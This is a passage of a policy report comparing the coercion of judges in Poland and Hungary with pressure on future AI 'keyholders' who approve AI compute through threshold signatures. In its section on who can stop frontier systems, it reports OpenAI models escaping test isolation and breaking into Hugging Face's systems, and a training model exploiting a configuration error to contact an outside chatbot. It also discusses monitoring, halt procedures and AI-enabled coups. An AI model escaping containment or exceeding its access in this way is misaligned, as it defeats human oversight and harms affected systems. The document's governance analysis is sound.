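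*Varga Zs. András szerint törvényesek voltak a pályázat nélküli tanácselnöki kinevezések* (Benics, 2026) reports that Varga maintained in a letter of 7 December that the appointments were lawful and that the council had no power to examine them. He summoned all the Kúria's judges to an extraordinary meeting on 9 December and asked them to wear their robes. As of 8 December, no decision by Baka was known.

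### Six questions to ask about a case

Outsiders rarely see the evidence in a case, but they can usually find out how officials are handling it. Six questions about the procedure distinguish most of the old cases from the better-founded new ones.

| Question | An old case | A new case |
|---|---|---|
| Was the rule clear beforehand? | Juszczyszyn: no. He could not have foreseen that an order for documents would count as a gross violation of the law | Pawełczyk-Woicka: doubtful. The charge uses the same vague phrase, about a power that left her wide discretion |
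| Who chose the people who decide? | Tuleya: a council filled mainly by parliament had nominated the Disciplinary Chamber's judges | Varga: parliament would decide, at the request of a head of state whom the same majority elected |
| Is the conduct a ruling or something else? | Ferek: a ruling. He refused to make a judgment enforceable | Iwaniec: suspected drunk driving |
| Does punishment come before judgment? | Morawiec: yes. She lost her work and half her pay for almost eight months, and prosecutors never charged her | Schab, Radzik and Lasota: yes, but the minister's order could last no more than a month |
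| Do officials treat comparable people alike? | Frąckowiak: no. Most judges could have faced the same charge over late judgments, including Radzik | Schab: disputed. Tuleya also refused to accept a decision he considered unlawful |
| Is there a prompt appeal to an independent body? | Juszczyszyn: no. Appeals went to another panel of the same chamber | Schab, Radzik and Lasota: uncertain. Żurek himself disputes the legality of the chamber that would hear the case |

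Iwaniec's drunk-driving case gives the least cause for concern. The rule is clear, and the conduct has nothing to do with judging. The president of the Chamber of Professional Liability lifted Iwaniec's immunity, and it would be hard to accuse Żurek of packing that chamber, since he has questioned whether it is a lawful court.

Schab and Tuleya are harder to compare. Each refused to accept a decision because he thought whoever made it lacked the power to do so. But other courts had supported Tuleya's position by ruling that the Disciplinary Chamber was not a court, whereas Schab relied mainly on his own reading of the law. Tuleya also only stayed away from questioning, while Schab, if prosecutors are right, went on using the state's powers against other people. These differences could justify treating them differently. Even so, a court should first settle whether the ministers' dismissals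 in 2025 were valid, because most of the criminal case depends on it.

In Hungary the main difficulty is who decides. Fidesz and its ally, the KDNP, do not accept Baka as a legitimate president. Their members stayed away from his speech to parliament in September, and Fidesz called the removal of his predecessor arbitrary, according to Népszava's *A Fidesz és a KDNP képviselői sem ültek be Baka András felszólalására* (2026). In 2012 Baka lost the presidency of Hungary's top court before his term ended, so he may find it hard to look neutral about the person who now holds the equivalent post. In his first speech as head of state he spoke of justice and self-restraint, as Németh reported in *Baka András igazságtételről és önmérsékletről beszélt* (2026). An independent panel could reduce the problem by establishing the facts about Varga's appointments before parliament votes.

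### Mixed motives

Because officials can fail some of these tests through carelessness and pass most of them while acting out of revenge, the European Court of Human Rights also considers whether the main purpose was improper, as it did in Juszczyszyn's case. The timing of events can help to show that it was.

Żurek's order of October 2026 would probably survive that standard. It had a plausible proper aim, since prosecutors suspected the three judges of running cases without authority and one of them of withholding files. But Schab had led the disciplinary system that pursued Żurek's colleagues, and had been accused of defaming Żurek himself. The prosecutors also answer to Żurek, and he wrote about the case as if they had already proved it. These facts don't show that revenge was his main aim, but they are reason to ask why he signed the order himself when the same provision lets a court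 president do it.

The order of events matters more in Varga's case. Magyar promised during the election campaign to remove him, and on 12 April 2026 called on him to resign. Amnesty's complaint about the appointments came seven months later, so the appointments cannot explain the original demand. In Baka's case, a similar sequence led the Strasbourg judges to require Hungary to prove it had another reason for removing him.

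If parliament removed Varga, the government would have better evidence than it had against Baka, whose competence nobody had questioned. Haász reported that the council made 13 objections to Varga's conduct and that three of his appointees gave up their posts. Hungarian courts had already ruled against him over his treatment of András Kovács. But Magyar has made it harder to argue that these would be the real reasons for removing him, because he has also called Varga Orbán's "janissary" and "extended fist". Varga said he was not allowed to comment on the insult.

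## How a publicly known AI keyholder could be pressed

No government or company is known to have a system in which several independent people must each approve a major use of AI computing. The people who can stop a powerful AI system today are mostly employees of the company that built it. Evidence about how a future AI keyholder might be pressured therefore has to come from the experiences of these employees and of people who hold other kinds of cryptographic keys.

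### Proposals for shared control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes a shared "start switch" for large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Manufacturers would modify AI chips so that a run could begin only after every party had signed it cryptographically. These parties could include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Nuclear weapons already have locks that take more than one authorised person to open.

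The same paper calls the idea speculative and suitable only for extreme risks. It warns that the idea could give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto. Signers would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, though the developer might have good reasons to keep the details secret.

Later proposals vary the rule. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that chips made under an international agreement have a built-in requirement for approval by all parties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, mentions a threshold rule requiring signatures from N of M governors. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would put thousands of small circuits on each chip. Each circuit would block essential functions unless it had recently received a licence made with an authoriser's key. The chips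 would stop by default, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip with no internet connection.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why someone might want to get around such controls. Leaders who try to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some refuse. Advanced AI could do much of the work of these soldiers and officials. The paper therefore calls for several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group controls them alone.

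Engineers are a long way from building a shared start switch. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and gave this one the lowest of four feasibility ratings. The switch has no prototype, and its designers have not settled who would choose the signatories or what would happen if one did not respond. The second question matters here because a jailed keyholder could not respond.

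Ansari also describes a proposal in which a group of governments would approve operating licences for chips, unanimously or by majority. The keyholders would then be officials following their governments' instructions, so a foreign power would do better to press those governments. Personal pressure matters most if keyholders are supposed to decide for themselves.

### Who can stop a frontier system now

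OpenAI tightened its controls after July 2026, when its models escaped their isolation during a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

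OpenAI can carry out a decision to stop a model much faster than its staff can reach one. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, or if the system itself fails. In an incident on 20 September 2026, a model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for about two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

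That article summarises OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. An internal safety advisory group may review decisions at each stage from training to public release, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These bodies can disagree with managers, but the arrangement is company policy, which the company can rewrite.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a group of keyholders reviews training runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for written safety arguments before a run starts or continues. A colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that three people then review it, and each can veto the run: the safety lead, the chief scientist, and either the head of research or a vice-president. In effect, this is a three-of-three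 rule, in which all three must agree, enforced by management instead of cryptography. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

### How many people a government would have to press

Suspending two judges can reverse the result on a closely divided court. But under a threshold rule that requires three of five keyholders to sign, arresting two who refuse does not by itself help the government, because the action still needs three signatures. To get them, the government has to change keyholders' minds, obtain their keys or appoint replacements.

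More generally, if *k* keyholders are already willing, someone who wants approval must win over *m − k* more. Someone who wants to block approval needs at least *n − m + 1* keyholders to refuse or be unable to act.

| Rule | Signatures needed to act | Missing signatures that block the action |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five | 2 | 4 |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 |
| Four of five | 4 | 2 |
| Five of five | 5 | 1 |

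If chips need regular licence renewals to keep working, blocking approval would also shut down systems already running. A hostile state or a blackmailer might then want keyholders to be unavailable, and a few arrests could be enough to block renewals. A government that depended on the same chips would want the keyholders to stay free, keep working and follow its orders.

### The employer

A company could dismiss a keyholder more easily than a government can remove a judge, because American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason. A company can also move employees to other work or leave them without staff. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Reorganisation can be good management or a way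 to press a keyholder, and outsiders find it as hard to tell which as they do in the case of the Hungarian court panel that lost András Kovács as its leader.

An AI company also has financial influence over its staff, who often hold much of their wealth in its shares. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised and dropped the provision, and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Even an unused clause can keep people quiet if they believe the company might enforce it.

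The directors who tried to remove Altman in November 2023 had the legal power to do so but could not make their decision last. Four of the board's six members voted to dismiss him in a dispute over trust in him, not over whether to halt a model. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. One of the four directors, Ilya Sutskever, publicly regretted his vote and signed the employees' letter. Altman was back in less than a week, and three of the four lost their board seats. The employees had a reasonable complaint, since the board had barely explained its decision, but most of them also stood to lose money if the company collapsed.

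In that case the pressure would have come from the keyholder's colleagues. Polish judges received legal help and money from associations with thousands of members, but AI staff have no comparable association. When 13 current and former AI company employees published a letter in June 2024 calling for a right to warn the public, all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

### Prosecution and secrecy orders

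Judges have immunity because the law gives them a public function. A company employee with a cryptographic key has no such protection, so a prosecutor could open a case without anyone's permission. Possible grounds include laws on trade secrets, computer misuse and the export of sensitive technology. Some such cases would be justified, since a keyholder who sold a key or leaked a model should face trial.

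A court can press a person for a key without accusing them of any crime, as happened to Ladar Levison, the owner of a small American email service called Lavabit. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one Lavabit user, widely understood at the time to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents about American surveillance. It obtained an order for the encryption key that protected the whole service. Levison objected that the key would expose all his roughly 400,000 users. He first supplied it as 11 pages of tiny print. A judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy two days later, after which he closed the service.

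The government argued that it had a lawful order for one person's data, that it would not look at anyone else's, and that Levison had delayed for weeks before offering a partial alternative. An appeals court upheld the fine in 2014, mainly because he had not raised his legal objections properly in the lower court. He had attended an early hearing without a lawyer.

Levison was also ordered not to discuss the demand. He could tell his users only that he had chosen to close instead of becoming "complicit in crimes against the American people". Secrecy can be necessary in an investigation, because a suspect who hears about it may flee. But it also prevents much of the help that Tuleya and Juszczyszyn received from colleagues and foreign courts, who could act because they knew what was happening. A keyholder whose work was already classified might not be able to tell even a lawyer of their own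 choosing.

### Tax, immigration and sanctions

A tax inquiry would affect a keyholder much as tax inquiries affected Waldemar Żurek and the family of Ashok Lavasa. Employee shares complicate tax returns, so an inspector would probably find more to question.

A keyholder who is not a citizen can also be pressed through their immigration status. Few judges have this weakness, because most countries require judges to be citizens, but many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. An employer can therefore threaten a worker's right to stay without involving any official, and an official can apply similar pressure by delaying a renewal.

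In December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had helped create the EU's rules for online platforms. It accused them of pushing American companies to censor Americans, which the five and European governments denied. Another of the five, Imran Ahmed, who runs a group that studies online hate, was a lawful US resident, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. None of the five was a keyholder, but the State Department targeted them individually over their work.

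Foreign sanctions, which the United States has used against judges of the International Criminal Court, would suit a dispute about an international group of keyholders. Sanctions could also stop the system from working if American companies supplied the signing equipment or ran the computers, because those companies might be unable to deal lawfully with a sanctioned keyholder. The keyholder would then be unable to sign, even if they had decided to.

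### The internet's root-zone keyholders

A group of publicly named people has helped control a cryptographic key since 2010. The key lets computers check that nobody has forged entries in the root zone, the top-level directory of the internet's naming system. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, uses the key about four times a year in ceremonies at guarded sites in California and Virginia.

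Volunteers from the internet community, called trusted community representatives, take part in ICANN's key ceremonies as a check on the organisation. At each site, seven of them hold keys to deposit boxes containing smart cards, and at least three of the seven cards are needed to operate the equipment. Seven more people each hold part of a key for recovering a backup, and five of them are needed to recover it. ICANN's website lists their names, and anyone can watch the ceremonies online.

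No government or criminal is publicly known to have coerced one of these representatives. This is encouraging, but the group is small, and secret pressure would leave no public record.

The role also offers little to someone who wants to misuse it. The representatives help to sign other keys, which the company Verisign uses for day-to-day signing over the following months, but they do not decide what the directory contains. A coerced representative would have to depart from a published script in front of ICANN staff, other volunteers and cameras.

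A missing representative does not cause an immediate crisis either. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped most of them from travelling, so several sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who signed enough material for nine months instead of the usual three. The arrangement kept the internet's directory secure, and it showed that staff could run a ceremony with the representatives' keys in their absence, if the representatives agreed.

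Like them, an AI keyholder would be named and would share authority. But the keyholder would make a real choice about whether a system should run, and might have to make it quickly when the system has great commercial or military value.

### Kidnapping for cryptocurrency keys

People who hold large sums in cryptocurrency are in the opposite position, because one person often controls the key, and anyone who obtains it can move the money within minutes, usually for good. Criminals have used violence to get these keys. The industry calls such crimes "wrench attacks", after a joke that hitting someone with a wrench is cheaper than breaking encryption.

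The security company CertiK counted 72 verified attacks worldwide in 2025, up from 41 in 2024. Twenty-five of the 2025 attacks were kidnappings, and France had the most attacks, with 19. Jameson Lopp, a security engineer, keeps a longer public list, compiled mainly from news reports, that goes back to 2014. Both counts miss victims who kept quiet, and better reporting could explain part of the increase. CertiK and Lopp's employer also both sell security. Nobody knows how many people hold large sums, so the figures can't be used to calculate any one holder's risk of attack.

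In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland and his partner. Balland co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for storing keys. The kidnappers cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom from another co-founder. Police freed Balland and his partner. That May, masked men in Paris tried to abduct the daughter and grandson of the head of a cryptocurrency exchange. As with the investigation of Żurek's parents and wife, attackers could put pressure on someone through relatives who held no key themselves.

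Ordinary criminals would have less reason to attack an AI keyholder, because the keyholder's signature would be harder to sell than cryptocurrency and, under a threshold rule, one signature would not be enough. A foreign intelligence service or a group planning to seize power might have more reason, and would have the resources to threaten several keyholders at once. The cryptocurrency cases are good evidence that public knowledge of a valuable key can lead to violence, but poor evidence of how often AI keyholders would face it.

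### Subpoenas and public attack

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. It was defending a lawsuit at the time by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the groups, Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages about a Californian AI safety bill, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said the dispute had made it very hard for his group to get insurance.

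Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding and coordinating its critics. He said such demands were normal in a lawsuit and deputies often deliver them. Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk funded their groups.

OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for documents about Musk and about the brief. It is less convincing for messages about a state bill, which had little obvious connection with the lawsuit. Nobody has shown that the company meant to intimidate the groups, but answering a broad demand takes lawyers and time, which are harder for a small organisation to spare. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the subpoenas and wrote that doing so might put his career at risk.

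A company, competitor or investor could make similar demands of a keyholder in a lawsuit over a decision to stop a system. A halt that cost customers millions would give them a plausible reason to sue, and the keyholder would have no functional immunity from having to explain the decision in court.

Public attacks could come from people who wanted the system to run and from people who wanted it stopped. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a man once linked to Stop AI, a protest group. The group said that he was no longer involved and that it was committed to nonviolence. Security staff advised people to remove their badges when they left. Removing a badge would not make a publicly named keyholder anonymous, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent them from answering false claims about what they had approved.

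### Judges and keyholders compared

The comparison below is for a keyholder who works for an AI company under rules like today's. A law creating the role could change most of the entries.

| | Judge in Poland, Hungary or Turkey | AI keyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from prosecution | Functional and procedural immunity, at least on paper | Usually none |
| Security of the post | Tenure, with removal only on legal grounds | An employment contract |
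| Source of pressure | Mainly the state and senior judges | The state, the employer, investors, foreign governments and criminals |
| Organised colleagues | Often an association or an elected council | No comparable professional body |
| Public record | Usually a hearing and written reasons | Possibly secret |
| Time to decide | Days to years | Possibly minutes |
| If the person is removed | Another judge takes the case | The signature is missing until someone appoints a replacement |

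A short deadline limits some forms of pressure. If an alarm gives staff 30 minutes to respond, a government can't open an audit and wait for its results. It would have to apply that kind of pressure earlier, perhaps by punishing a keyholder who had stopped an important system, so that the others would remember it at the next alarm. During the alarm itself, a call from a superior or a threat to a relative would be more effective than any legal proceeding, and the keyholder would have little time to ask anyone for help.

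## Protecting AI keyholders, and what each protection costs

How well a threshold rule resists coercion depends on how likely each keyholder is to yield and whether keyholders yield separately or together. Nobody has measured either, so the probabilities used here are invented for illustration.

### Five or seven approvals out of nine

Suppose an action needs five approvals from nine keyholders, all of whom would refuse if left alone. A coercer threatens them all, and each yields with probability *p*, regardless of what the others do. The chance that exactly *k* of them yield is:

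C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ

C(9, k) is the number of possible groups of *k* people among the nine. If *p* is 0.2, the chance that five particular people yield and the other four hold out is 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 0.00013. There are 126 such groups of five, so the chance that exactly five people yield is about 1.7%. Adding the chances that six, seven, eight or all nine yield brings the total to about 2%.

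The table's last column covers the reverse case, in which all nine would approve the action if left alone and the coercer wants to block it.

| Chance that each keyholder yields | Five-of-nine rule: forced approval | Seven-of-nine rule: forced approval | Seven-of-nine rule: forced block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 0.03% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 2.5% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% | 91% |

Under the five-of-nine rule, blocking also takes five people, so a forced block and a forced approval are equally likely. Raising the threshold to seven makes a forced approval about 60 times less likely when *p* is 0.2. But three refusals are then enough to block, so the chance of a forced block rises from 2% to 26%.

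A coercer also benefits when some keyholders sincerely support the action. If two of the nine already do, the coercer needs only three of the other seven, and the chance of success under the five-of-nine rule rises from 2% to 15%.

A high threshold suits decisions where a forced approval would be much worse than a forced delay, such as starting a dangerous training run. A high threshold is riskier if chips need regular approval to keep running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to limit the damage from a blocked approval, in which chips without a licence would fall back to a basic set of rules. These rules could still allow small clusters and work that someone had permanently approved in advance, such as running popular models. A kidnapper who kept three keyholders from signing could then hold up new development, but most everyday services would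 continue. However, nobody could withdraw a permanent approval if one of those models later proved dangerous.

### How one punishment changes the odds

The formula multiplies the keyholders' probabilities together, which is correct only if they decide independently. A visible punishment undermines that independence by giving them all the same reason to be afraid.

If the coercer has one keyholder arrested for refusing, five of the remaining eight would have to yield. The chance of that is about 1% if each still yields with probability 0.2, but about 17% if the arrest raises each keyholder's probability to 0.4.

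If keyholders react to intimidation in the same way, the risk that enough of them yield can rise even when the average keyholder is no more likely to yield. For example, the prosecution of a former keyholder might be equally likely to frighten all nine current ones, so that each yields with probability 0.4, or to anger them so much that nobody yields. The average probability is still 0.2, but the chance of at least five forced approvals rises from 2% to about 13%.

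### Different countries and employers

Keyholders who share a government or an employer can all receive the same threat at once. Under a five-of-nine rule, no government or company should have power over more than four of them. Under a seven-of-nine rule, the limit is two, because three refusals block the action. The nine keyholders would then have to be spread across at least five countries and five employers.

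The experience of judges gives this measure some indirect support. Several Polish judges got help from European courts that their own government did not control. But living abroad does not protect people completely. Judges of the International Criminal Court lost accounts in Europe because of American sanctions.

Spreading keyholders across several countries also has drawbacks. Developers would have to show sensitive details of their systems to people in each country, and some of those countries might use their keyholders to spy. Decisions would probably be slower, and some keyholders would live under governments that protect them poorly.

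### Anonymous judges in Colombia and Peru

A coercer cannot threaten keyholders without knowing who they are. Colombia applied this idea to judges after drug lords tried to force its government to cancel extradition agreements with the United States. *Columbia's Faceless Justice* (Nagle, 2000) reports that from the mid-1980s they threatened, assaulted or murdered dozens of judges and prosecutors whom they could not bribe. *Colombia's Secret Courts* (Pahl, 1993) reported that roughly 1,600 judges had received threats against themselves or their families. Colombia used anonymous or "faceless" judges for more than nine years. Peru used them for terrorism cases from 1992 to 1997, when judges feared revenge from the guerrilla group Shining Path.

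Guim (2017) reports in *The Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* that convictions rose in both countries, but the judges did not stay anonymous. Shining Path responded by stepping up violence against judges and prosecutors in general, and people in the courts then leaked the anonymous judges' names to protect themselves. In Colombia, the judges were unusually lenient towards defendants who could make someone reveal a name. Guim relies on newspaper articles from 1991 and 1992, early in both programmes, so the evidence for later years is weaker. In The Christian Science Monitor's *'Faceless' Justice in Drug War Faces Scrutiny in Colombia* (1997), a defender of the Colombian system argued that anonymity could not fully protect judges but made them much harder to reach. Both accounts may be right, if secrecy stopped ordinary criminals but failed against organisations that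 could bribe or frighten insiders.

Guim also explains why secret votes tend to come out. A government that wants to punish whoever ruled against it can threaten every judge who might have done so, which gives those who ruled in its favour a reason to name the others. Nine anonymous keyholders would face the same temptation if a government threatened them all after a refusal.

Many people would know the keyholders' names, including payroll staff, tax officials and security guards. If 50 people know a name and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 40% in one year and 92% over five.

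Cryptocurrency owners have already suffered from such leaks. DL News cites French media reports that a tax employee had been passing investors' identities to criminals, and describes a hack that exposed data on 50,000 customers of a tax-reporting service. After a 2020 leak at the device maker Ledger, hundreds of thousands of records with customers' addresses and phone numbers appeared online, according to the researcher Olejnik. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023) reports that victims of a similar leak said they could not change their home as easily as an email address.

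Anonymity also prevents legitimate scrutiny. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in several Peruvian cases that anonymous judges violated the right to a fair trial, because defendants could not assess a judge's competence or discover a conflict of interest. *Los “jueces sin rostro”* (2025), by the Mexican policy institute México Evalúa, describes these rulings and adds that no data show that anonymity protects judges' integrity. The paper opposed a bill that President Claudia Sheinbaum had sent to Congress in June 2025 to allow anonymous judges in organised crime cases. It argued that Mexico should first properly apply its 2012 law on protecting people involved in criminal cases. The Wilson Center's *Blind Justice Always Has a Face* says that others may see anonymous judges as a sign that Mexico cannot keep its judges safe.

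Secrecy can also protect the government that chooses the judges. President Alberto Fujimori created Peru's anonymous courts soon after he dissolved Congress and took control of the judiciary in April 1992. Under Guatemala's dictatorship of 1982 and 1983, masked judges tried alleged murderers, rapists and leftist rebels, according to The Tico Times' *Guatemalan Courts Tout ‘Faceless Judges’* (2005). A government could similarly fill a secret group of AI keyholders with loyal officials without outsiders knowing.

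A secret keyholder would also go without much of the help that Polish judges received. Colleagues can't raise money for someone whose role they don't know about, and a keyholder can't ask for public support without revealing that role.

### Named judges in Italy

Italy mostly protected its anti-Mafia magistrates without hiding their names. In 1980 the Palermo prosecutor Gaetano Costa signed the indictments of 55 alleged drug traffickers after nearly all his fellow prosecutors had refused. News of his isolation leaked out, and the Mafia killed him that August. Palermo's investigating magistrates then formed a pool. They shared what they knew and all signed each order, so that killing one of them would no longer stop an investigation and nobody would be singled out for signing alone.

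The pool's work led to the Maxi Trial of 475 alleged Mafia members, which began in 1986. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, describes a special courtroom inside a prison, with armoured doors, bulletproof glass and a ceiling built to withstand an air attack. The judges and lay jurors deliberated in isolation for 36 days and convicted most of the defendants.

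These measures protected the trial better than they protected the people involved. The Mafia killed Rocco Chinnici, who had founded the pool, in 1983. In August 1991 gunmen killed Antonino Scopelliti, the prosecutor preparing to defend the convictions before Italy's top court. His murder remains unsolved, but the apparent aim was to delay the case until the legal limit on the defendants' detention expired. The court upheld the convictions less than six months later. In 1992 the Mafia killed Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, the pool's best-known members.

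AI keyholders could copy the joint signature quite cheaply by publishing each decision in the name of the whole group. Bodyguards and secure buildings would cost far more and would disrupt the lives of keyholders who might serve for years.

### What witness and juror protection offers

The American witness protection programme gives people a new name, town and job. Because this removes them from their old lives, it could help a former keyholder in serious danger but not one who is still serving.

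Anonymous juries are a closer model. American courts sometimes hide jurors' names in organised crime trials, but judges or lawyers can still question them beforehand about possible bias. Jurors also serve briefly, and nobody knows who to threaten until the court selects them.

AI keyholders could similarly be chosen by lot. Suppose each decision needs five approvals from a group of nine, and a coercer controls six people. If all six sit on a permanent group, the coercer can force an approval. If a computer instead draws nine people at random from a pool of 30 for each decision, the chance of drawing at least five of the coercer's six is about 0.5%. However, the organisers would have to train and protect 30 people, and an urgent decision might have to wait until enough of the nine could be reached. A coercer could also attack the draw.

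### Partly disclosed identity

As a compromise between full publicity and full secrecy, an organisation can publish the keyholders' names but not their votes, or disclose the names only to a court and a supervisory body.

Threshold signatures can hide keyholders' votes. Each keyholder has a separate share of a key, and enough shares together produce one valid signature. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) compares two older types. An accountable signature reveals everyone who signed, while a private one reveals neither the signers nor how many were required. In 2022 the cryptographers Dan Boneh and Chelsea Komlo proposed combining the two in a scheme that hides the signers from the public but lets someone with a tracing key identify them if they misuse their power.

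Like a secret ballot, hidden votes make it hard for a briber to check whether a keyholder has kept a promise. But a briber can still promise to pay all nine keyholders if the action goes ahead, whoever approves it, and a kidnapper can watch a keyholder sign. Whoever holds the tracing key also becomes a target.

Ecuador has tried a different form of partial disclosure. In August 2026 its judicial council approved rules that let judges choose to appear as digital avatars. The council's president denied that this made them faceless judges (Jimenez Mora, 2026, *Judicatura aclara medida de seguridad para la justicia*). Two weeks later, *Avatares digitales para jueces* (Jimenez Mora, 2026) reported that legal experts thought physical security and institutional support should come first.

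The table gives the likely effect of each arrangement.

| What outsiders know | Prosecution | Smear campaign | Kidnapping | Bribery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and votes | Easy to aim at a particular vote, but colleagues and courts can respond | Easy to start; the target can reply | Keyholders and relatives are exposed | A briber can check the vote; journalists can look for unexplained wealth |
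| Names only | A government must guess who refused or threaten everyone | Attackers must guess or blame the whole group | Still exposed | Harder to enforce a deal |
| Neither, but a court and a supervisory body know the names | The government may learn the names; the court can intervene | Little risk before a leak | Little risk before a leak | Harder to find a keyholder; the supervisory body can check finances |
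| Neither, and almost no officials know the names | May go unnoticed | Little risk before a leak, but hard to answer after one | Best protection before a leak | Hard for outsiders, but insiders may escape detection |

Secrecy is most useful against criminals. A government could often find out who the keyholders were, and an employer would usually know already, so publicity is more useful against them. If governments and employers are the main threats, it is probably better to publish the names, as the internet's root-zone keyholders do, but to keep home addresses and information about relatives private. If kidnapping is the main threat, the case for hiding names is stronger, though the organisation should expect them to leak eventually.

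### Immunity, legal costs and pay

A law could require prosecutors to get an independent body's permission before charging a keyholder or demanding a key. It would have to cover both because a court can compel someone to hand over a key without charging them, as the Lavabit case showed. The cases of Polish and Turkish judges show that such a law fails if the government gains control of the body or prosecutors can decide that an exception applies.

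Dividing the power to appoint members of the body that protects keyholders would make that body harder to capture. Guim gives the example of a five-member council in which no party has a majority. Any three members can form one, so there are ten possible majorities, and a judge who loses the support of one group may find another. Judges on Costa Rica's constitutional chamber serve eight-year terms and stay on unless a majority of the legislature votes against them. No party had enough votes to do this alone, and the chamber became one of the most independent courts in the region, though its independence may have had other causes too.

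Immunity could also delay the trial of a keyholder who took a bribe, and it would not bind countries that had not agreed to it.

Prepaid legal defence and a guaranteed income would reduce what a keyholder loses if punished. In the earlier example, a judge who stood to lose €60,000 was tempted to yield once the chance of punishment passed 25%. If a fund covered half of the loss, she would hold out until the chance passed 50%.

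Thousands of Polish judges could share the cost of supporting suspended colleagues. But if one of nine keyholders on equal pay lost 40% of their salary, each of the other eight would have to give up 5% of theirs to make up the loss. A small group therefore needs money set aside in advance, in a trust that neither the employer nor the government can take back. The fund would have to last for years, because some Polish suspensions lasted that long. It would sometimes pay people whose removal was justified, although its rules could require repayment after a final conviction.

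### Publishing every proceeding

An authority or employer that opens a case against a keyholder could be required to publish that fact automatically, for instance within two days. Keyholders would not have to decide whether to go public, and nobody could hold their silence or openness against them. They would also get the kind of early warning that helped the Polish judge Włodzimierz Wróbel, which a secrecy order like the one imposed on Lavabit prevents.

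Automatic publication would also spread baseless accusations, as the Hungarian press did in 2022, and news of one keyholder's prosecution might frighten the others into giving in. Publishing only who opened the case, and under which law, would do less damage than publishing the full allegations. Real criminal investigations sometimes need secrecy, so a court could allow publication to be delayed until a fixed date. The supervisory body should still hear about the case at once.

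### Removals, empty seats and substitutes

A government that is one approval short can get it by removing a keyholder who refuses and appointing someone loyal. A pause on replacements while a keyholder challenges their removal would prevent this. The number of approvals required would also have to stay fixed. Suppose the rule were a majority of the keyholders still in office, and four of nine favoured an action. Arresting two of the five who refused would leave four supporters among seven, a majority.

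The court order that kept Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board offers some support for a pause, because it stopped President Trump from filling her seat.

But empty seats make it easier to block an action. Under a seven-of-nine rule, three empty seats stop every approval until the pause ends. Choosing substitutes in advance would solve this, much as American courts have alternate jurors hear a whole trial in case a juror drops out. They should also receive their key shares in advance, because creating a share for a new person usually requires as many keyholders to cooperate as an approval does.

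Each stored share is one more thing to steal, and a coercer might target the substitutes first if they had less protection. If the next substitute in line were already loyal to the government, the government would have a reason to remove a keyholder who refused. Choosing the substitute by lot after a seat becomes vacant reduces this risk.

### Duress signals and delays

A keyholder threatened at gunpoint needs a way to appear to cooperate. They could have a second PIN that seems to approve the action but counts as a refusal and warns the other keyholders. A delay between approval and action would give the others time to respond.

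CertiK's *Intel3D H1 2026 Wrench Attacks* (2026) recommends similar precautions for people who hold cryptocurrency, including code words for families, signers in different places, and a way to freeze funds that doesn't depend on the person under threat. In one of its cases, the family of a South Korean man kidnapped in Malaysia paid about $3 million, and the Malaysian authorities then froze and recovered about $2.5 million of it. CertiK counted 52 verified physical attacks in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier, and home invasions rose from one to 20.

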